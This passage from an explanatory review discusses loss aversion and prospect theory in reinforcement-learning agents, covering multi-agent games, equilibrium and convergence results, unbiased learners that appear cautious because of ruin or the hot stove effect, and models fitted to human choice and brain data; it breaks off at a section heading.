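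Experimenters can also screen out agents that have memorised their data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) estimates the probability that a trained agent is overfitted and rejects the agent if that probability exceeds a set threshold. Over two months in 2022 when the crypto market crashed twice, the less overfitted agents had higher returns than the more overfitted ones and an equal-weight portfolio.

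Real markets have only one price history to test on. If two strategies have uncorrelated returns and their annual Sharpe ratios differ by 0.2, it takes around 200 years of data for the difference to reach two standard errors. Most of the evidence about λ will therefore have to come from simulated markets, where experimenters can generate as many years of data as they need.

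## Loss-averse agents in games

A biased agent acting alone cannot earn more than the unbiased optimum. In a game, other learners adjust to what the agent does, so the same bias can raise or lower its reward.

In the game of Chicken, loss aversion makes a driver more cautious, and an opponent can exploit that caution. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get −10. An unbiased driver goes straight only if the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains (λ = 2.25) and value is linear in each, the threshold rises to 95.3%. A learner that plays against such a cautious driver will often learn to go straight, and the loss-averse driver then loses 1 point in every round.

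Chicken also has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own, where both drivers choose at random. Each driver's odds leave the other indifferent between swerving and going straight. Two unbiased drivers each swerve 90% of the time and average −0.1. If one driver is loss-averse, the unbiased one has to swerve 95.3% of the time to keep it indifferent. The loss-averse driver then averages slightly above zero, and its unbiased opponent still averages −0.1. Learners rarely stay at this equilibrium, because if one driver swerves slightly too often, the other does better by going straight, which gives the first more reason to swerve.

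### A penalty for earning less than the partner

*Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) tests whether loss aversion can help two learners share the prizes in a game called the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time and must choose between two cafés, one better than the other. If they choose different cafés, one gets the larger prize and the other the smaller. If they choose the same one, both get nothing. In the simple version, each player commits to a choice at the start of the round. In the moving version, the players travel towards the prizes and can change direction on the way.

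Over many rounds, one player can always take the larger prize, or the two can take turns. Both patterns give the pair the same total, so turn-taking changes only how they divide it.

Each agent was an ordinary Q-learner that remembered only the outcome of the previous round and, in the moving version, also observed both players' positions. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla changed the reward to

perceived reward = r − α × max(0, partner's recent total − own recent total) − β × max(0, own recent total − partner's recent total)

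where a recent total is the sum of an agent's last two rewards. The printed formula has mislabelled subscripts. The version here follows Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, who took theirs from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Their formula averages the penalties over all the other players.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla trained 100 pairs of agents for 10,000 episodes, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agents began by acting entirely at random and stopped exploring at episode 8,500. In both versions of the game, turn-taking appeared sooner with α = 0.5 and β = 0 than without the penalty.

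A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the prizes are 4 and 1, and one agent always gets the 1. Over two rounds it has received 2 and its partner 8, so the penalty is 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the small prize is worth −2. If the agent contests the large prize and both get nothing, the totals are 1 and 4, and the round is worth −1.5. After a second clash the totals are equal and there is no penalty. Accepting the small prize is therefore worse than contesting the large one, and the one-sided pattern breaks down. If the agents take turns, each receives 5 over any two rounds and neither is penalised. Comparing only the latest rewards would penalise the agent with the smaller prize even when they took turns, and Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla report that the two-round total was important for their results.

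Without the penalty, the agents could always learn to take turns in the simple version, but only with a discount factor above 0.995, a learning rate below 0.5 and more than 100,000 episodes. In the moving version, unlike the penalised agents, they learned to put off the decision by changing direction forever, so the experimenters had to cap the length of an episode.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla put the human figure at around 25 rounds. It comes from the experiment in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016), which introduced the game. The 284 pairs played 50 or 60 rounds for a few cents each, and many never shared evenly. Hawkins and Goldstone measured fairness as the number of larger prizes the less successful player won, divided by the number the other player won. The average was between 0.51 and 0.69, depending on the condition, where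 1 is an even split. Unlike Q-learners, people also start the game knowing what taking turns is.

The learning agents' score was the same kind of ratio, and it can be high without any turn-taking. Two agents that win the large prize at random over 1,000 rounds will typically score about 0.95. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla also set the score to 1 if nobody wins the large prize, so a pair that clashed in every round would get a perfect fairness score, and they mention that some pairs may tie forever. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied a related game with a single prize, up to ten Q-learners and no penalty. The agents often scored above 0.9 on a fairness ratio based on payoffs, but did 34% to 74% worse than random players on the main measure of alternation. The speed-up from the penalty may well be real, but the evidence would be much stronger with a score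 that tracks the order of wins and a random baseline.

### Inequality aversion and loss aversion

The penalty makes an agent averse to inequality, which differs from the loss aversion in the earlier sections because the agent compares itself with another agent and has no reference point of its own. If it were alone, it would choose an even chance of +10 or −6 over a sure 1, as an unbiased agent would, because there would be no other agent to fall behind. The name comes from the idea, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to Fehr and Schmidt, that people dislike earning less than others more strongly than they dislike earning more than others.

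Hughes and colleagues gave groups of five deep-learning agents these preferences in two video games. In Harvest, the agents collect apples that grow back only if enough others remain nearby. Any agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. An agent concerned only with its own reward gains nothing from fining others, but one that is averse to earning less than the others will fine those that take too much. The fines make over-harvesting unprofitable, and a single such agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, though the group lost a lot of reward to fines along the way. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty signal, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the signal helps by making a distant consequence of over-harvesting immediate.

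In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. Aversion to earning less than others did not help, because fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive to it. Aversion to earning more than others helped, because an agent can reduce its "guilt" by cleaning. But it worked only when most of the group had it, and selfish agents could exploit those that did.

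### Why an equilibrium may not exist

Every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium if the players maximise expected reward and can choose actions at random. The proof relies on players being willing to randomise between equally good actions. Under prospect theory, a player can like two actions equally and still dislike tossing a coin between them.

Suppose a driver takes road A or road B, and an inspector watches one of them. The fine is 4 on road A and 1 on road B, and the inspector gets 1 for each catch. If the driver is unbiased, the inspector watches road A 20% of the time and the driver picks each road half the time.

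If the driver has CPT preferences with the usual parameters and a reference point of 0, the roads are equally bad when the inspector watches A about 14.6% of the time, and each has a value of −1.62. A coin toss between them is worse, with a value of −1.78, because it halves the chance of the large fine but reduces the weight on that fine only from 21% to 14%. Whatever the inspector does, one of the roads beats the coin toss, so the driver never tosses. But the inspector is willing to watch at random only if the driver is equally likely to be on either road. If the driver always takes one road, the inspector watches it and the driver switches, so no pair of strategies is stable.

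Equilibrium in beliefs fixes this by interpreting the probabilities differently. The driver picks one road, and the 50% describes how unsure the inspector is about which one. A belief may give weight only to strategies that are best replies. When the inspector watches A 14.6% of the time, both roads are best replies, so an even belief is allowed, although an actual coin toss would not be. Waldner and colleagues cite a 2014 thesis by Phillip Leclerc, who proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium, even when the reference points depend on the players' strategies, as long as they vary continuously with those strategies and stay within fixed bounds.

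Leclerc's best-known case is Ochs' game. Player 1 gets 4 if both players choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second, while player 2 gets 1 whenever the choices differ. If both players maximize expected reward, in equilibrium player 1 chooses the first action half the time and player 2 does so 20% of the time. Under prospect theory, Leclerc found no ordinary equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in beliefs, where these probabilities are about 50% and 5%.

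Loss aversion and probability distortion have less effect on equilibria without randomness. If the reference point is fixed and every player's outcome is certain, there are no probabilities to distort, and the value function never reverses the order of two sure amounts. These biases can still affect which of several such equilibria the learners reach.

### Seven small games

Waldner and colleagues simulated games between agents with and without prospect-theory preferences, with two players and two actions each. Their unbiased agent is a Q-learner. Their "learning human" also keeps ordinary value estimates, one for each combination of its own and its opponent's action, and applies cumulative prospect theory (CPT) only when it chooses. It treats each action as a gamble, using the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as the probabilities. Their "aware human" does not learn. It knows the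 payoffs, assumes the opponent will reply in the opponent's own best interest, and picks its action on that basis.

Every pairing ran for 50,000 steps, both with no memory and with a memory of the last two rounds. The reference point followed the agent's past rewards, its opponent's past rewards or the agent's own value estimates. The table describes the learners.

| Game | No memory | Memory of two rounds |
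|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Nearly all defect | Nearly all defect |
| Matching Pennies | Mostly near 50–50; the unbiased agent strays against the learning human and earns less | Choices as lopsided as 9 to 1, rewards about even |
| Stag Hunt | Mostly the better equilibrium; two unbiased agents reach the worse one | Mostly the better equilibrium; two unbiased agents play about 50–50 |
| Battle of the Sexes | The learning human gives way to its opponent | Several pairs near 50–50 |
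| Chicken | Mostly one swerves and one goes straight | Many pairs swerve about 60% or 80% of the time |
| Crawford's example | Each player sticks to one action | Each player sticks to one action |
| Ochs' game | Player 2 picks its first action about 50% or 10% of the time | Several clusters, none at the equilibrium in beliefs |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exceptions to defection all involved the learning human. Without memory, it cooperated about 10% of the time against the aware human when its reference point followed the opponent's rewards. With memory, two learning humans did not always defect against each other when each one's reference point followed its own rewards. Waldner and colleagues could not identify a cause.

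In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet, the player who prefers that place receives 3 points and the other receives 2. If they don't, both get nothing. Under two of the three reference rules, the learning human gave in to a learning opponent 90% of the time. It held out for its own favourite the other 10%, which almost always earned it nothing, so it averaged about 0.2 points per round less than if it had always given in. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to the flattening of the value curve, because the estimates were so far above the reference point that the two actions seemed nearly equal in value to the agent.

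The aware human beat every learner at this game because it assumes its opponent will adapt, so it always plays for its own preferred outcome. An expected-reward player with the same assumption would do the same, so prospect theory doesn't explain the advantage. When two aware humans played each other, both held out for their preferred outcomes and earned nothing. In Chicken, both went straight and got −10 in every round.

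In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 3 each if they cooperate on a stag and 1 each if both settle for hares. Pairs of learning humans without memory reached the stag under two of the reference rules, while pairs of unbiased agents never did. This difference is more likely due to the learning human's table, which includes the opponent's action while the unbiased agent's does not, than to the bias, since CPT changed the learning human's choice in at most about 0.4% of rounds. Isolating the bias would require an agent with the same table and beliefs but no distortion.

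CPT affected choices much more in Ochs' game, where it changed almost half of them under two of the reference rules. The learners still did not settle at the equilibrium Leclerc calculated. The way the agent measures losses may be part of the problem. It learns values relative to its average reward, and these values are fixed only up to an added constant. Subtracting a reference point measured in ordinary rewards can therefore make the same action count as a gain or a loss, depending on how the estimates drift.

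The single-action play in Crawford's example has a simpler explanation in the payoffs that Waldner and colleagues print. Player 1 gets 2 or 0 from the first action and 0 or −1 from the second. The first action is better whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply to it is the second action. Any sensible pair, biased or not, should settle on those actions, and the unbiased pair did too. Waldner and colleagues instead present the example as a game in which CPT players have no ordinary equilibrium, and they read the single-action play as a confirmation.

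In Waldner and colleagues' experiments, the learning human agent never earned more than a different kind of opponent in the Battle of the Sexes. They call this the first sign of a competitive disadvantage but leave open whether the agent has one. In Chicken and Matching Pennies, neither side had a clear advantage, and rewards often stayed the same even when behaviour changed a lot. They did not compare any of the agents with human players.

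### When learning settles down

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes an environment whose probabilities stay the same. When two agents learn together, each one's policy changes, so the probabilities the other faces also change, whether or not either agent is biased. Existing convergence proofs for agents with prospect-theory preferences therefore restrict the game or the bias.

*Multi-agent reinforcement learning with prospect theory* by Danis and colleagues (2023) was an early attempt to build cumulative prospect theory (CPT) into several learners at once, all with the same kind of preferences. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) proves that value iteration converges for a CPT player if every reward is at least 1 and the player already knows how the others will act. The condition on rewards keeps the agent on the part of the utility curve where the slope is below 1, so the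 argument resembles the one for a single agent, but it also means that the agent never experiences a loss.

In *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (2024), Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues study agents whose rewards depend on a combination of their neighbours' actions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their CPT learners converge to an equilibrium in which each agent plays its best reply as judged by its own distorted values. In their experiments, agents with higher loss aversion tended to cut themselves off from their neighbours.

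In repeated games, cumulative prospect theory (CPT) preferences can change where learning leads. Phade and Anantharam (2018), in *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences*, study players whose forecasts are calibrated, meaning that an action they predict with 30% probability happens about 30% of the time. When expected-reward players act on such forecasts, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which players follow a shared signal, as drivers follow a traffic light. The play of CPT players can end up outside the corresponding CPT set, so Phade and Anantharam defined a larger set that includes it.

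The strongest guarantees cover games with a shared goal. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) studies games in which each player chooses a number, such as how much electricity to use. A player's payoff is a share of a collective benefit plus a private reward seen through prospect theory. These games have a potential, a function that rises whenever one player improves its own payoff, so the players can find an equilibrium by increasing it. There may be several equilibria, but adding a small extra term to the potential leaves only one, which is nearly an equilibrium of the original game.

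Even then, players who improve their choices one at a time can get stuck. In one of their examples, both players receive

5 − |x₁ + x₂| − 0.1 × (x₁² + x₂²)

The best outcome is 5, when both players choose 0. At 4 and −4 each gets only 1.8, but a player who moves alone from 4 to 3 gains 0.7 from the last term of the payoff and loses 1 from the middle term, so the move lowers that player's payoff. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues avoid getting stuck there by replacing the potential with a simpler function that equals it at the current choices and lies below it elsewhere. The players move to the maximum of that function and repeat the process. This method converges exponentially fast to the best point, even when the payoffs have sharp corners.

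Their proof requires the perceived rewards to be concave, meaning that the curve never bends upwards. A loss-averse value function meets this condition if it is a straight line on each side of the reference point, because the slope is smaller for gains than for losses. Tversky and Kahneman's value function does not, because it bends upwards for losses.

Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement in a November sequel, *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games*. They assume instead that the potential is flat only at its highest points, and they prove that the gap between the potential and its highest value shrinks by at least a fixed fraction every round. The proof needs smooth value functions, so a designer has to round off the corner at the reference point that makes the agent loss-averse. In both papers, a coordinator helps the players compute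 the equilibrium from known payoff functions, whereas a Q-learner has to discover its payoffs by trial and error.

Some human traits make equilibria easier to compute. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Behavioral Economics* studies agents that are risk-averse and boundedly rational. Boundedly rational agents choose better actions more often, but not always. When agents have both traits, their equilibria are tractable to compute in every game with finitely many actions and a fixed number of rounds, unlike ordinary Nash equilibria. Risk aversion here is a general dislike of uncertain outcomes and has no reference point, so the result does not carry over to loss aversion.

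## Unbiased learners that look loss-averse

An agent can turn down good gambles even if its designer built in no bias. It does so when a loss could end the run, or when it sees only the results of the options it picks. Someone who watches only the agent's choices could mistake this caution for loss aversion.

### One loss away from ruin

Chen studied an agent that has a stock of points and maximises ordinary discounted reward. At each step it chooses between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one that either wins or loses. The payoff is the agent's reward and also changes its stock. If the stock falls to zero or below, the run ends with a penalty.

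In one version, the safe action gives 1 point. The risky action wins 24 points with a probability of 65% and loses 30 otherwise, an average gain of 5.1. The penalty is 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. With more than 30 points, the agent always takes the risky action. With 30 or fewer, a single loss would end the run, so the agent takes the safe action until it has enough points to survive a loss.

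A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose future rewards are worth 50 to an agent that survives the step, whatever its stock. The safe action is then worth 1 + 0.95 × 50 = 48.5, and the risky action is worth 5.1 + 0.95 × (0.65 × 50 − 0.35 × 100) = 2.7. Even without the penalty of 100, the risky action would be worth only 36, because ruin also ends all later rewards.

The same agent does the opposite when prospects are bad. In another version, the safe action always loses 16 points, and the risky one wins 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise loses 50, an average of −18. The penalty for ruin is 100,000. The agent cannot avoid ruin, but discounting makes later ruin less bad. With 10 points left, playing safe ends the run at once and is worth about −95,000. A win would take the agent to 40 points, enough for two more safe moves before the third ruined it. Gambling is therefore worth at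 least −89,600, so the agent gambles even though the risky action loses more on average.

Chen's agent avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses, as prospect theory describes, although its rewards and probabilities are undistorted. Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) discuss a similar pattern in biology called the energy budget rule, in which a foraging animal seeks risk when it is in danger of starving and avoids it otherwise.

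Chen solved 495 versions of the problem exactly. In all 69 versions with bad prospects, the agent gambled in the states closest to ruin. Chen's Q-learning agent, whose estimates closely tracked the exact values, also learned both policies. Starting every run at a random position helped, because the agent often began near ruin and could learn what happens there. An agent that always began with a large stock would reach ruin much less often.

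### The ratio of value drops to value gains

Chen also derives a number that resembles λ. It is the fall in the value of the agent's position after a loss, divided by the rise after a win, when prospects are good and ruin is far away.

Without any danger of ruin, the first version above would have a value of 5.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 102 at every position. The true value falls short of this by a gap, which is larger the closer the agent is to ruin. Far from ruin the agent always takes the risky action, so the gap at any position is γ times the average gap after the next move. This makes the gap shrink by a constant factor, z, with each win. If a loss is r times as large as a win, each loss multiplies the gap by z^(−r). The factor z therefore satisfies

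γ × [ p × z + (1 − p) × z^(−r) ] = 1, with z between 0 and 1

where p is the probability of winning. The ratio of the drop to the gain is

(z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

With p = 0.65, γ = 0.95 and r = 1.25, z is about 0.60. If the gap is now 100, a win cuts it to 60, so the value of the position rises by 40. A loss raises the gap to 189, so the value falls by 89. The ratio is 89 / 40, or about 2.23.

The penalty for ruin does not appear in the formula, because it scales every gap equally. The ratio grows when wins become more likely or the agent discounts the future more heavily. Across the 343 versions with good prospects, the formula's median error was 0.14%. Random noise in the moves, up to half the size of a loss, lowered the ratio by less than 10%.

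The match between 2.23 and Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 is partly a coincidence of the payoffs. Their λ compares a loss with an equal gain, while Chen's ratio here compares a loss of 30 with a win of 24. For a rise and a fall of 24 in the same world, the ratio is 1/z, or 1.67. In the versions with equal wins and losses, which make a cleaner comparison, the ratio is 1.55 at a win probability of 55%, 2.14 at 65% and 4.34 at 80%, so an environment can produce almost any ratio above 1.

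The ratio is also a poor guide to the agent's choices. Far from ruin, where the ratio settles at 2.23, the agent takes the risky action at every step. The gap there is so small that changes in it are negligible compared with the rewards of 24 and −30. The agent chooses cautiously only when it is within one loss of ruin.

Chen's model has one dimension, two actions and one boundary, and it leaves out framing, probability weighting and reference points. Chen argues that ruin is sufficient to produce these patterns, without claiming that it is the only cause or that it explains human behaviour. Chen does see a match with experiments in which measured loss aversion depends on the payoffs on offer, such as Walasek and Stewart's. But the formula's ratio rises as losses grow relative to gains, while in Walasek and Stewart's experiments the median λ was highest when gains were larger than losses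 and lowest when losses were larger than gains. Their participants also faced no risk of ruin.

### The hot stove effect

Unbiased learners can become cautious even without a risk of ruin. James March showed in simulations in 1996 that learners can become risk-averse just by avoiding options that turned out badly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

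Suppose the choice is between a gamble that pays +10 or −6 with equal odds and a safe payment of 1. An unbiased agent keeps a plain average of the payoffs it has received from the gamble, and gambles as long as that average is at least 1.

| Step | Choice | Payoff | Average payoff of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gamble | +10 | 10 |
| 2 | gamble | −6 | 2 |
| 3 | gamble | −6 | −0.67 |
| 4 | safe | +1 | −0.67 |
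| 5 and later | safe | +1 | −0.67 |

The agent never corrects its wrong estimate because it gets no more information about the gamble. By coincidence, an agent with λ = 2 that weights bad surprises more than good ones also learns a value of −0.67 for this gamble.

An agent that overestimates the gamble after early wins keeps gambling, which lets it correct the error. After two wins its estimate is 10, and more payoffs bring that down towards the true mean of 2. Half of all agents lose on the first try and stop immediately. About another third stop later, so about 83% of these unbiased agents end up refusing a gamble whose average payoff is twice that of the safe option.

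An agent can undervalue an option without abandoning it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. An early average of +1 makes up 2 of 12 observations and shrinks to about 0.17 on average, while an early average of −1 makes up 2 of 3 and shrinks only to −0.67.

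The error in this example is proportional to the standard deviation, and it is −0.705 when the standard deviation is 5. When two options have the same mean, the more variable one therefore looks worse on average, so the learner appears risk-averse.

Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who correctly combine their observations with prior knowledge, have no error on average. Most of them still underestimate the mean, but a minority overestimate it by enough to balance this out. In one simulation, 57.7% of learners had estimates below zero, although they all knew that the true mean was equally likely to be positive or negative.

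Standard learning algorithms have the same weakness. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that the recorded average of each option is too low in expectation under several common rules for choosing between options, including one that picks the best-looking option most of the time and a random one otherwise. Suppose two options each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and an agent tries each once, then tries whichever did better again. The expected average for each option is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that this negative bias holds when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. If the experimenter looks only at the option that came out best, the recorded average can be too high.

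The direction of the effect also depends on the shape of the gamble. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that an unbiased learner may come to prefer a sure payment to a symmetric gamble with the same mean, even under an optimal learning policy, but that a gamble with rare large losses can make learners seek risk. Suppose a gamble pays 3 with 95% probability and −17 otherwise, and the safe option pays 2. Both options have a mean of 2, but after ten tries about 60% of agents have never seen the loss, so they prefer the gamble and appear not to mind losses.

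### Exploration and missing information

How strongly the effect shows depends on how fast the agent learns and how much it explores. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, used a safe option that pays 1 and a risky one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Their agents had a single learning rate and chose by the softmax rule. Using a result of Denrell's, they show that such an agent eventually prefers the safe option if

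learning rate × (1 + 1 / temperature) > 2

At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 comes to prefer the risky option, which is correct, while one with a learning rate of 0.5 comes to prefer the safe one. The fast learner overreacts to each bad payoff and then rarely tries the risky option again, so its estimate of that option tends to stay too low.

Slower learning and more random choices therefore reduce the effect, but they also make an agent stay longer with options that really are bad, as Denrell and March point out. The low learning rates for bad surprises that evolved in Homma and Takezawa's simulations helped in a similar way by keeping agents from leaving a good gamble too soon.

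In the run above, exploration would eventually correct the estimate. An agent that picks a random action one step in ten returns to the gamble about once every 20 steps, and each visit adds a fair observation. Payoffs vary a lot, so the correction can take hundreds of steps. In a world like Chen's, a random gamble at the wrong moment would end the run, so exploring at random can also give the agent a reason to be cautious.

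Showing the agent the gamble's payoff at every step, even when it chose the other option, works faster without sacrificing reward. The agent then includes a new payoff in its average at each step, so how much it learns no longer depends on luck. After 100 steps about 10% of agents would still have an estimate below 1, and after 1,000 steps almost none would.

Human experiments fit this account but do not isolate it well. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons and showed them only the payoff of the button they pressed. One button always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 3.2. The students chose the better button 48% of the time. When the better button instead paid 32 points with 10% probability, for the same mean, they chose it only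 22% of the time.

All of these payoffs were gains, so a loss multiplier with a reference point of 0 cannot explain the choices. In the second problem, however, people who rely on a few recent payoffs would also avoid the risky button, because they would usually see only zeros. In the first problem, two students never pressed the better button, so a bad experience with it cannot have put them off.

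In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people who saw the payoffs of both options chose the risky one 47% of the time, against 44% for people who saw only the payoff of the option they chose, a small but statistically significant difference. In Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's simulations, agents that partly copied the majority also chose the better, risky option more often, mainly because copying brought them back to it after they had given it up.

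### Telling a built-in bias from an emergent one

Researchers who fit λ to choices usually assume that the chooser knows the odds and that only the payoffs affect the choice. If either assumption is wrong, the error will distort the fitted λ. Suppose one of Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's fast learners takes the safe payment of 1 more than half the time. If we assume that it knows the gamble's true distribution and measures losses from the safe payment, linear prospect theory implies a λ above 3.5, even though the agent's real λ is 1.

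Choices alone may not reveal the mechanism, even when a researcher compares several models. In *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, three models chose the sure option about equally often. The first had unequal learning rates, the second had a curved value function, and in the third, surprise lowered the value of an outcome. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* describes the same ambiguity outside the laboratory, where a founder who avoids a new venture after a failure may dislike risk or may have stopped collecting evidence about ventures.

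An agent's settings don't always predict its behavior. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained neural-network agents on many choices between a certain and a risky option, with a setting for their attitude to risk. The agent with the neutral setting was slightly risk-averse, probably because of noisy exploration during training.

Changing the task is more informative than fitting more models to the same choices.

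| Change to the task | Built-in loss aversion | Caution from ruin | Hot stove effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the payoffs of unchosen options | stays | stays | fades |
| Remove the point of no return | stays | disappears | stays |
| Give the agent the exact odds | stays | stays | disappears |

A researcher who cannot change the task can simulate an unbiased learner in it and fit the same model to the simulated choices as to the agent's. If the simulated learner's λ is above 1, the environment, the sampling or the fitting method caused it, so only a higher λ in the agent is evidence of a built-in bias.

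### Counting the same caution twice

Adding a loss multiplier to an agent that already has reasons to be careful may make it too careful. Suppose a gamble wins 4 with 90% probability. Otherwise it loses 10 and ends the run, so the agent also loses future rewards worth 20. Refusing changes nothing. For an unbiased agent the gamble is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × (10 + 20) = +0.6, so it accepts. With a multiplier of λ = 2.25 on the immediate loss, the gamble is worth 3.6 − 0.1 × (22.5 + 20) = −0.65, so the agent refuses. The unbiased agent already treated the loss of 10 as a loss of 30, so an observer who saw only the immediate payoffs would estimate its λ at 3, and that of the loss-averse agent at 4.25.

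The hot stove effect adds to a built-in bias in the same way. Suppose a gamble pays +10 or −2 with equal odds, and the safe option pays 1. The gamble is worth 4 to an unbiased agent and 2.75 to an agent that multiplies losses by 2.25, so both would take it if they knew the odds. If they have to learn by averaging the payoffs they receive, 54% of the unbiased agents and 73% of the loss-averse ones give up the gamble for good. The multiplier lowers the average after every loss, so a shorter run of bad luck is enough to make an agent stop choosing the gamble.

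## Biased agents as models of people

A biased agent meant to model people has to match their choices better than an unbiased agent does, regardless of how much reward it earns.

### Slot machines with equal averages

In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012) had 16 people play five slot machines in a brain scanner. One machine always paid 40 cents, one always paid 20, two paid nothing, and a risky one paid 40 cents or nothing with equal odds. Players had to learn these payoffs by playing. The main comparison was 30 choices between the sure 20 cents and the risky machine, which pay the same on average. Most players preferred the sure 20 cents, a few preferred the risk, and individual preferences shifted from one session to the next.

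Niv and colleagues fitted three learners to each person's choices. The first was ordinary, with a single learning rate. It can look cautious because it tends to avoid the risky machine after bad luck and then learns little more about it (the hot stove effect). To weaken that effect, the experiment included many trials with only one machine on offer, so people kept learning about the risky machine. The second learner had a curved reward, so 40 cents could be worth more or less than twice 20 cents. The third had different learning rates for good and bad surprises. If it weighted bad surprises twice as much as good ones, it would value the risky machine at 13.3 cents and the sure machines at exactly what they paid.

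The model with a curved reward fitted significantly better than the ordinary learner for 6 of the 16 people, and the model with unequal learning rates did so for 14. These two models have the same number of parameters, and the one with unequal rates fitted better than the one with a curved reward for 15 people.

The brain scans gave a partly separate test. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain, followed the prediction error. When a machine appears on the screen, the prediction error is the value the player expects from it, so the researchers could estimate each machine's value from the scans. The higher a person's signal for the sure 20 cents relative to the risky machine, the more often that person chose the sure 20 cents (a correlation of 0.60). With 16 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.85. The curved-reward model also predicts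 that cautious people's signal for the sure 40 cents will be less than twice their signal for the sure 20 cents, but Niv and colleagues found no sign of this.

Nobody in this experiment lost money, so an agent that multiplies negative rewards by λ would have behaved exactly like the ordinary learner. The results therefore support a bias in the prediction error but provide no evidence about λ in the reward. The players who preferred the risky machine would have a λ below 1. The models also left out any habit of repeating choices and started all estimates at zero, both of which can distort fitted learning rates.

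### An investment game

Shen and colleagues used a longer task with real losses. Thirty people played stockbrokers for 80 rounds of three decisions each, investing 0 to 3 euros at a time. The size of an investment also determined which stock came next. Investing boldly led to a sequence of stocks that returned an average of 90 per round, while the most cautious sequence lost 9.75. Seventeen people mostly followed the best sequence, six mostly followed the worst, and seven had no clear preference.

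The biased agent passed its prediction errors through a curve shaped like prospect theory's, with separate slopes and exponents for positive and negative errors. Shen and colleagues compared it with ordinary Q-learning and with an agent that applied the same kind of curve to the reward. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Compared with ordinary Q-learning, the criterion was 23 lower for the agent with the curve on the reward and 500 lower, or about 17 per person, for the agent with the curve on the prediction error.

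The rival model with the curved reward is penalized for seven parameters, although one is redundant because doubling the whole reward curve and halving the sharpness of the model's choices leaves every choice probability unchanged. The extra penalty totals at least 160 points over 30 people, but removing it would not close the gap.

Shen and colleagues' model includes Niv and colleagues' model as the special case with straight lines in place of curves, but they did not fit this more important rival separately. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether explaining people's choices requires curves or only unequal slopes. They report that most people's exponents were below 1 for both good and bad surprises, which matches the shape of Tversky and Kahneman's value function. They do not report the ratio of the two slopes, so the study gives no estimate of λ.

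The match with prospect theory is also incomplete, because applying this shape to prediction errors makes an agent underweight rare gains. The best and worst sequences differed by about 100 points per round, so some of the cautious players may not have worked out which investments led where.

The brain data again favoured the biased model. Its value estimates correlated with activity in the striatum, the cingulate cortex and the insula, while those from ordinary Q-learning predicted no activity even at a lenient threshold. Shen and colleagues concluded that applying a curved function to the prediction error can produce sensitivity to risk without a separate risk signal in the brain. However, the brain does seem to have such a signal. In *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025) had 41 people rate cues and outcomes.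 The front of the insula tracked errors in predicted risk, the gap between how far an outcome was expected to stray from the average and how far it did, so people may use both mechanisms.

Neither Niv and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested their models on choices left out of the fitting. Their results therefore show that a biased agent describes the participants' choices better, but only suggest that it would predict new choices better.

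### Working backwards from choices to goals

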